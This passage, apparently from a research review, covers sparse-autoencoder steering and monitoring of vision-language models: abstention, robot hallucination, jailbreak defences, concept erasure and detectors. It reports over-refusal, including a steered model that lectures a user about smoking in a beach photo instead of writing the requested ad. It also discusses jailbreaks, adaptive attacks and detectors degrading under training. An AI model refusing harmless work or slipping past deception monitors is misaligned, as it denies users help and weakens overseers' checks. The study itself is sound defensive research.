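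Dr. No's lead over logit bias on MM-UPD comes entirely from questions that don't fit the image. On the other two kinds of question, logit bias averages 40.5 and Dr. No 37.9. The logit bias results on the mismatched questions look wrong, and an error in the setup could explain them. Raising the score of the abstention option can only make a model abstain more often, so it shouldn't lower accuracy on unsolvable questions. But with a bias of 0.5, that accuracy fell from 78.1% to 56.3%.

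The comparison with dense steering on MM-UPD has a different problem. At layer 16, where Dr. No works best, dense steering was too strong even at the lowest setting tested. It cut accuracy from 76.3% to 42.3% on the solvable versions of questions whose altered versions don't fit the image. A weaker setting might have done better.

Changing the wording of the abstention option may matter as much as steering. Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information" and report that steering with Dr. No then raised the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4. But the accuracies they list give a harmonic mean of 38.4 for the unsteered model (32.9% and 46.1%) and 36.4 for Dr. No (25.6% and 63.0%). If the accuracies are right, the new wording alone did about as well as Dr. No with the old wording, and adding Dr. No to the new wording made the result worse.

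The effect is specific to the selected features, since steering with random SAE features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6, barely above the unsteered 35.2. However, the selected features may represent the model's decision to abstain rather than its assessment of the evidence. At layer 24, one feature separated correct abstentions from correct answers almost perfectly in the GQA data, with an AUROC of 0.998. A feature that is active whenever the model is about to choose "Unanswerable" would separate them equally well, and raising its activation would resemble applying a logit bias a few layers early.

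### Robots that act on a false belief

In robot control models, a hallucination can be an action. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define state hallucination as continuing a task as if the robot had reached a state that it hasn't. For example, a robot may close its gripper on empty air, move to a plate as if it were carrying an object, and open the gripper there. A robot that touches a bowl but lets it slip doesn't count as having hallucinated the grasp.

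The researchers trained SAEs on visual tokens and compared features across successes without hallucination, failures with hallucination and other failures. They averaged each feature over a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object. They then picked five region-feature pairs associated with hallucination and five associated with success.

Instead of steering the model while it runs, their method, SOUL, retrains it with LoRA. The loss is

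loss = average of z² over hallucination features − λ × average of z over success features

where the first average uses attempts that failed with hallucination and the second uses clean successes. The SAE stays frozen and isn't needed after training.

| Simulated tasks and model | Method | Attempts with hallucination | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA | Original | 70.0% | 26.0% |
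| LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA | SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | Original | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% |

In 50 attempts on a real robot arm, SOUL raised the rate of success without hallucination by an average of 20 percentage points. These gains are much larger than those from steering LLaVA, and they concern completed tasks rather than benchmark answers. But SOUL was compared only with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the actions from hallucinated failures less likely and nearly destroyed its ability to do the tasks. Because SOUL also learns from successful attempts, comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same attempts would show how much of the improvement depends on SAE features.

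### Small and older models

Most of the evidence on images and answers comes from open models released in 2023 and 2024, and none of these studies steered a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Hasanov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B, which is recent but very small. On that model too, Dr. No scored higher than the best uncertainty-based method on UNK-VQA (39.6 against 38.3) but lower than the best one on average on MM-UPD (53.8 against 55.7).

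Steering tends to help less when a model already hallucinates less. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, CHAIR_S without steering was 55.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 30.2 for LLaVA-NeXT, and the gain from CNS fell from 3.9 points on the first model to 1.0 on the second. SSL's gain over greedy decoding also fell, from 8.4 points to 4.4. The POPE gains from CNS stayed about the same, but they may largely reflect the use of sampling.

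Larger models also did better on the altered colours. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how often the colour in the picture outscored the expected colour at the model's final layer. This share rose from 58% to 87% between the 8- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. The larger models still sometimes favoured the expected colour, but the researchers didn't test whether steering would correct these errors.

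## Suppressing harmful content

A model can describe an image correctly and still use it to help with a harmful request, such as building a fake website for a well-known brand. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but some users get around the training with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply. Steering is another defence. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in text-only models, so the simplest way to steer is along that direction. An SAE might allow finer control by removing the harmful features and leaving everything else in place.

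### A dictionary of 15,661 concepts

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, try this on multimodal language models. Their method, DACO, prepares its features in six steps:

1. Take the main word for every noun concept in WordNet, which gives 15,661 concepts after removing duplicates.
2. For each concept, use CLIP to rank the captioned images in CC3M. Keep the 50 best matches and 50 random images from the worst-matching quarter.
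3. Run both groups through the model and compute the concept's difference-in-means direction.
4. Have a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rate each concept as harmful or harmless.
5. Train a TopK SAE on activations from CC3M, with the concept directions as the decoder's starting values.
6. Average the directions of the top-ranked harmful concepts. Label a feature harmful if its cosine distance from this average is at most 0.11, and find harmless features in the same way.

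The ranking in step 2 favours images when both the picture and the caption match the concept. It uses the distance √(−ln s_image − ln s_caption), where the similarities s are between 0 and 1. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a distance of 1.18, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.55, although both pairs have the same average.

DACO then edits five middle layers while the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer:

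h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ + γ Σ dⱼ

The first sum runs over the harmful features and cancels any activation they have. The second runs over the harmless features and adds each feature's direction at a strength of γ = 0.7. Only the first sum depends on the request, because the second adds the same vector at every token.

The threshold in step 6 makes the control coarser than the size of the dictionary suggests. A cosine distance of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, so DACO cancels only features that point roughly the same way as one average harmful direction. A feature for a specific danger, such as poisonous mushrooms, stays active if its direction is further away than that.

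Luo and colleagues compared DACO with a safety prompt and two other steering methods. ActAdd adds ten harmless concept directions and subtracts ten harmful ones at a fixed strength. MOP breaks each activation down into concept directions without an SAE and subtracts the harmful part. The first number in the table is a safety score on JailBreakV-28K, a set of jailbreak attempts. A classifier gives 100 for a safe answer and 50 for a controversial one. The second number is accuracy on MMMU, a set of image-based questions from 30 academic subjects.

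| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.3, 54.6 | 20.3, 34.6 | 64.9, 66.3 |
| Safety prompt | 62.2, 51.6 | 31.0, 32.8 | 75.5, 62.9 |
| ActAdd | 67.5, 44.1 | 55.9, 29.2 | 84.7, 53.2 |
| MOP | 75.2, 49.6 | 69.0, 32.6 | 92.6, 59.5 |
| DACO | 84.1, 52.1 | 80.3, 33.1 | 97.0, 62.0 |

DACO gave the safest answers on all three models. It also lowered MMMU accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 points, although the paper's appendix describes its accuracy as matching the unsteered model's.

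None of these baselines uses a single refusal direction. The nearest is a method by Khayatan and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues adapted for Qwen. It scored 77.2 for safety and 48.8 on MMMU, and DACO did better on both. But Luo and colleagues seem to have chosen DACO's threshold using its results on the same benchmarks, JailBreakV-28K and MMMU, while they followed earlier work in setting ActAdd's strength.

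It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the SAE. DACO beats MOP by 8.9 points on Qwen, but MOP also doesn't add harmless directions, so either the SAE or those directions could explain the lead. Initializing the SAE from the concept directions matters less. A TopK SAE without that initialization scored 82.2 and 50.5, within two points of DACO on both measures.

The labels are only partly convincing. For one jailbreak, the concepts nearest to the most active features included "criminal record" and "aggressiveness", but also "franchise", "quotation" and "capitalization". Luo and colleagues think the active features match the intent of the request.

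### Choosing a better direction in text-only models

A text-only study makes a more direct comparison with a single direction. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, select features by how a jailbreak changes them, so they don't need names. They take a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak, and compare feature activations on the words that the two prompts share. Over 2,020 such pairs, they look for features that shift consistently, rank them, and reverse the shift in the top ones:

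h′ = h + α Σ Δₖdₖ

Here Δₖ is the feature's average activation without the jailbreak minus its average with it.

This sum doesn't depend on the input, so, as Assogba and colleagues point out, a developer can compute it once and add it as one ordinary vector. Running the SAE to make the same edit takes 13 to 29 times as long. The SAE therefore helps to choose a better direction, but at runtime the edit is no more selective than difference-in-means.

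The table gives safety scores out of 100. For the standard attacks, the researchers chose each steering method's safest setting among those that lowered no measure of general ability by more than 10 points. The table uses a limit of 25 points for an adaptive attack, which keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers.

| Model | No defence | Safety prompt | Difference-in-means | SAE | Adaptive attack: no defence | Difference-in-means | SAE |
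|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

On standard attacks, the SAE clearly beat difference-in-means on Llama and Qwen but tied with it on Gemma-2-9B. The SAE's advantage was much larger against the adaptive attack. Simpler defences remain competitive. On Llama, the safety prompt gave safer answers than the SAE at this setting, with no loss of general ability. On Qwen, a fine-tuning method called latent adversarial training did better than the SAE on both safety (79.5) and general ability, though it used about twice as much training data.

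The labels of the selected features don't show what the features do. Of the 25 that ranked highest in Llama, the first has a label about freedom of speech, but others have labels about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java code. All 25 were weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 were never active there, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by switching off features that the plain request activates. Effective steering often took tens or hundreds of features, which may be why earlier attempts with only a handful did poorly.

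### Removing concepts from image generators

Text-to-image models offer the most concrete test of suppression, since a classifier or a person can check whether the concept appears in the image. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by an embedding of the prompt. The SAE can go in either the denoising network, which generates the image, or the text encoder, which produces the prompt embedding.

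Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, chose the first. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on the output of a block where the prompt influences the image. Every training vector stands for one position in a 16-by-16 grid at one of 50 denoising steps. To find a concept's features, they calculate

score = (feature's share of all activation with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

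A feature scores 0.28 if it provides 30% of the activation when the prompt asks for a dog and 2% otherwise. Few features score highly, and the method selected an average of 1.9 per object.

SAeUron multiplies a selected feature's activation by a negative number when that activation exceeds the feature's average over the validation prompts. For styles, the multiplier is minus the feature's average activation on the concept, so if that average is 2, an activation of 3 becomes −6. This pushes the image away from the concept rather than only removing the feature's contribution.

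Cywiński and Deja tested this on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. The table compares it with SalUn, which retrains the model's weights. "Same kind" means other styles when the target is a style, and other objects when the target is an object.

| Target and method | Target not recognised | Same kind still recognised | Other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
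| Style, SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| Object, SAeUron | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
| Object, SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

SAeUron does little damage when it removes styles, but more when it removes objects. After it removed an object, a classifier failed to recognise the requested style in almost a quarter of images, compared with fewer than one in 200 for SalUn. Overall image quality was about the same for the two methods, with an FID of 61.4 for SAeUron and 61.1 for SalUn. (FID measures the statistical difference between generated images and a reference set, so lower is better.) The benchmark tests the removal of targets such as butterflies and cartoon style, so these results don't show how well SAeUron would remove violence or nudity.

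Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, did test harmful content, with an SAE on the text encoder, which reads the prompt. They don't pick features one by one. They encode a short list of words for the unwanted concept, add up the decoder directions of the features that these words activate, and subtract the result from the embedding of every prompt:

x′ = x − λ Σ cₖdₖ

Here cₖ is a feature's activation on the concept words and λ is 0.5 or 0.7. If the SAE reconstructs well, the sum is close to the words' embedding minus a constant. Subtracting that embedding directly, without an SAE, would therefore be a useful control, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

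Kim and Ghadiyaram's method reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.36% on a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The SAE had been trained on the same prompts, which may have helped. On four sets of adversarial prompts that it had not been trained on, the average fell from 87.05% to 4.28%. Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness, but their table lists a lower average, 1.68%, for MACE, which retrains the model. Their method is the best of those that leave the weights unchanged.

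Steering reduced the quality of ordinary images only slightly. On COCO captions, FID rose from 16.7 to 18.7, and a CLIP score for how well images match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 30.8, whereas MACE lowered it to 28.7. In a study with 22 volunteers and 50 harmless images, people preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Strong steering sometimes changed other details, such as the style of a bench. However, COCO captions are a weak test of whether steering affects neighbouring concepts, because few of them would involve swimwear or medical illustrations.

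Both methods leave the concept in the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the edit gets it back. The same is true of *SAEmnesia* (2025), which adds supervision to the SAE's training, and of *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which trains the SAE to keep different concepts' activation patterns apart. Some prompts may also bring the concept back while the edit is in place. Cywiński and Deja tested this with an attack that optimises a short prefix for the prompt, and SAeUron lost little of its effect, much less than the methods they compared it with.

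### Failing to see and declining to help

The kind of edit that keeps an unwanted concept out of an image generator's pictures can make a multimodal language model describe users' pictures falsely. When Pach and colleagues suppressed a knife feature, LLaVA called the knives on a cutting board wooden utensils. A model edited this way may never give dangerous advice about knives, but it would mislead a parent who asks whether the kitchen counter is safe for a toddler.

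An intervention can prevent harmful answers by removing the information that an image contains a knife, or by keeping that information and changing what the model does with it. A safety benchmark that checks only whether the answer is harmful does not distinguish between the two, because a model that fails to detect a weapon also gives no advice about using one.

An example that Luo and colleagues take from MOSSBench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look risky, shows the difference. The user shares a beach photograph with cigarettes in it and asks for an advertisement for family holidays. Without steering, Qwen wrote the advertisement. With ActAdd, it lectured the user about smoking and did not discuss the beach. With DACO, it noted that smoking harms health and the environment, then wrote the advertisement.

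With DACO, the model could evidently still detect the cigarettes, since it mentioned them unprompted. One reason may be that DACO edits only the answer's tokens, so the model can still use the unaltered visual tokens. Suppressing the knife feature, by contrast, changed the visual tokens. But DACO cancels harmful features while the model writes, which could still make it avoid naming what it detects. A follow-up question such as "What objects are in this photograph?" would test this. Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether steered descriptions stay true, and MMMU's academic questions probably wouldn't reveal such an error.

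On MOSSBench, which tests for over-refusal, Qwen refused 9% of the harmless requests without steering, 11% with DACO, 12% with MOP, 18% with ActAdd and 22% with the safety prompt. DACO's increase came mostly from harmless images that look dangerous, where refusals rose from 13% to 17%. In the text-only study, Assogba and colleagues also found that stronger steering reduced compliance with harmless requests, but the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell faster.

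A refusal rate doesn't measure whether a steered model makes unwanted remarks about smoking or describes a knife as a spoon. A test for such errors could pair each photograph of a weapon with two requests, one for a plain description and one for help in hurting someone. The model would pass only if it named the weapon in its description and refused to help. Using features only to flag requests, without changing any activations, would avoid the risk of false descriptions.

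## Using features to check a model

A developer can use a feature to check for a property only if the feature is active when the property is present and inactive otherwise. This is a stricter requirement than for steering, which works if changing the feature changes the output as intended. A property that has no feature can't be checked this way.

### Recall, precision and coverage

Recall is the share of inputs with the property that activate the feature. Precision is the share of inputs activating the feature that have the property. In this section, coverage is the share of relevant properties for which the dictionary has a usable feature, which is a different measure from Olson and colleagues' coverage of a WordNet category. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE has features for about 60% of London's boroughs. Even if each feature had a recall of 95%, a search for every borough would catch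 only about 57% of them.

Precision depends on how rare the property is. Suppose a feature for weapons has a recall of 95% and is wrongly active on 1% of photographs without a weapon. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a weapon, 100,000 photographs divide up like this:

| | Weapon | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Feature inactive | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

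Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, a precision of about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of photographs with and without weapons, the same feature would have a precision of 99%. For half the alarms to be right when weapons are rare, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

A precision of 9% would be far too low for blocking users automatically, but it could be good enough for choosing which photographs a person should review. The reviewer would look at 1,094 photographs instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 weapons.

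Recall is harder to measure than precision. Reviewing the alarms shows how many are false, but the five missed weapons are among 98,906 other photographs, about one in every 20,000. Testing the feature on photographs already known to show weapons is more practical, as long as nobody used the feature to find them.

### Features in medical models

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) examined MAIRA-2, a multimodal language model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of its language model. GPT-4o described each feature from 50 examples, then used the description to predict which of about 200 other examples activated the feature.

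Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but always answering "active" would score about 0.67, as always answering "yes" does on POPE. More than 46% of the descriptions may therefore be no better than always answering "active". A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96.

The descriptions had consistently higher recall than precision, which Bouzid and colleagues take as a sign that they were too general. The two measures swap when a feature is used as a detector, because the share of examples fitting the description that activate the feature is the description's precision but the detector's recall. These features would therefore tend to miss cases that their descriptions cover. The exact rates wouldn't carry over to a hospital, because the test was balanced and used only strong activations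 as positive examples.

Duplicate names have a similar effect. Among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, the researchers found seven apparent duplicates, including two features for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Anyone who monitored only one might miss cases that activate the other.

The study also provides more evidence about the text of reports than about X-rays. The researchers gave GPT-4o no images because they doubted that it could interpret X-rays reliably, and they kept only the last of each image's 1,369 visual tokens.

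*MedSAE* (2025) applies an SAE to MedCLIP, a contrastive encoder for medical images, and uses another model, MedGemma, to name the features. The highest detection accuracy it lists is 0.82, for a description that begins with severe pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). "Normal adult chest radiograph" scores 0.70. Accuracy doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. If one X-ray in ten shows a condition, a feature that never activates is still 90% accurate. According to the paper, medical experts still need to validate the features.

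### Comparing CLIP before and after adaptation

Researchers can also use features to check how adapting a model to a new task changed it. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adds trained tokens to CLIP without changing its weights. MaPLe might do better because it detects concepts that CLIP missed, or because it connects the same concepts to the right classes.

To find out, they ran both models on 11 classification tasks and used PatchSAE to list the features most active for each class. They counted the features that were prominent in both models, only in CLIP (lost) or only in MaPLe (gained). These are the average counts per class for four of the tasks, on the classes that MaPLe was trained on:

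| Task | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy | Features kept | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the prominent features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from remapping existing concepts to classes, with EuroSAT the one clear exception. When they kept only the top features for each class, MaPLe was also more accurate than CLIP with the same number of features.

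Results on classes left out of MaPLe's training fit this explanation, since a new link between a feature and one flower wouldn't help the model recognise another. Accuracy on these classes fell from 69.3% to 68.4% for flowers and from 62.4% to 55.8% for EuroSAT.

The comparison could miss a concept that appeared only after adaptation, however, because PatchSAE learned its dictionary from the original CLIP and may have no feature for it. Lim and colleagues used an SAE trained on MaPLe to check only the experiment that turned features off, not the count of features gained and lost. The result is also weak evidence about adaptation that changes a model's weights. To look for a new and unwanted concept in a retrained model, a developer would need an SAE trained on that model too.

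### Ordinary probes on the same task

If a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, there is a simpler tool. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations:

P(property is present) = σ(w·h + c)

Here h is the activation, w and c are learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. An SAE probe applies the same kind of classifier to a few feature activations instead of h. Researchers hoped the SAE probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when labels were scarce or the inputs changed.

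Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes improve performance on 113 text-only classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then tested it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods slightly lowered average performance, although an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 tasks. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

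An earlier positive result for SAE probes came from pooling, which uses each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. The probes beat ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% without pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. The percentages would fit 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the exact rates are uncertain.

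In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results, also on text. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Their hardest test used datasets and jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen in training. It also included harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

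Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction had lost some of the information a probe needed for new kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. Smith and colleagues also say that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not have a feature for it.

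Even the ordinary probe would raise mostly false alarms if harmful prompts were rare. If its scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.999 would allow it to catch 95% of harmful prompts while flagging about 0.3% of harmless ones. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, only about 23% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful for some work, such as investigating puzzling failures. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend that work on a known target start with a well-tuned probe, given the same number of labels as the SAE method.

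None of these comparisons involved images. The result may well apply to multimodal language models, since their activations are the same kind of vector, but nobody seems to have run a test on this scale with photographs.

### Finding properties nobody has named

Training a probe requires labels, so someone has to know in advance which concept to label. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that whether the concept is known in advance explains the conflicting results on SAEs. In the studies with negative results, researchers chose a concept and used the SAE to detect it or steer towards it. In the more successful studies, they used the SAE to find unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. A dictionary of features gives researchers a list of candidate properties, while a probe can test only the property it was trained on.

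An early version of the DeepMind team's data drew harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. One of the features that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE helped improve the data for the ordinary probe that outperformed it.

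Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human- and AI-written text, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But they could also find the pattern without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large text collection and looking at the tokens that scored highest. This weakens the claim that such discoveries need an SAE. An SAE still has some advantage, because it can list cues separately, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix several of them.

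The cases Peng and colleagues present in detail are text-only. An audit of a chest X-ray classifier is a better test for images. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in classifying pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier may learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease.

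The researchers planted this shortcut deliberately. They trained a classifier on 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 showing neither, using activations from RAD-DINO, an image-only encoder. They then searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's output.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
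3. Ask a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to score how likely each feature is to be a misleading cue, without giving it any drain labels.
4. Use the high-scoring features to estimate a set of directions in the activations, then retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on them.

In one version, the prompt in step 3 asked about tubes and similar devices, which gave 24 features. In the other, it asked about anything that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung, which gave 38 features, including some for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of images. The second version is closer to real discovery because the prompt didn't name drains as the cue to find.

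The main measure was the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, each present or absent. It was 33.3% for the classifier with the shortcut and 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Penalising the directions from the SAE features matched or exceeded the result from balanced data in several cases.

That result shows features contributing to a successful repair, but the numbers are rough. Each of the four groups had only 25 test patients, so the 56% accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, and "exceeded" means little. It is also barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question.

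The audit was easier than a real one in two ways. The drain predicted the label perfectly, which should push drain features to the top of any list. Also, although the language model was given no drain labels, step 4 apparently used a set of 600 X-rays that the researchers had balanced with such labels. A hospital that didn't suspect drains couldn't assemble that set. A simple difference-in-means direction computed from drain labels also closed most of the gap, so the SAE is worth the effort mainly when nobody has thought of the cue.

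A feature doesn't need to be as reliable for discovering a problem as for monitoring it. A chest drain feature with a recall of 30% is enough to make a radiologist suspect that the model relies on drains, even if another training run wouldn't produce that feature. Once they know what to look for, they can label a few hundred X-rays, train an ordinary probe and measure its recall and precision directly.

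### What a silent feature shows

An inactive feature is good evidence that a property is absent only if the feature has high recall. In the weapon example, a photograph that doesn't activate the feature has about a one in 20,000 chance of showing a weapon, down from one in 1,000. If recall were 10% instead of 95%, the chance would be about one in 1,100, so an inactive feature would be almost no evidence that the weapon is absent. If nobody has measured recall, we can't tell which case applies.

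Recall measured on one kind of input may not hold for another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified mentions of living rooms in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Similarly, a visual feature could detect weapons in photographs but miss them in drawings.

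Absorption also creates gaps, such as when the "dog" feature fails to activate on dalmatians. If a property has no feature at all, checking more features from the same dictionary won't help, because the information may exist only in the reconstruction error.

Every linear detector at one layer can miss a property that the model still represents. In another experiment, on DINOv2 and photographs of birds, Fel and colleagues removed the information about the background that a linear classifier could detect. A newly trained linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Each SAE feature computes its activation from a single weighted sum, so it would probably miss the background at the edited layer too.

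Detectors can also get worse when a developer trains the model against them. In a text-only experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised a language model for relying on a direction associated with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The training reduced sycophancy, but it also lowered the direction's AUROC as a detector from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe could still detect sycophancy. If a developer trains a model to keep a "deception" feature inactive, the feature may later stay inactive because the model has become more honest or because the feature no longer detects deception.
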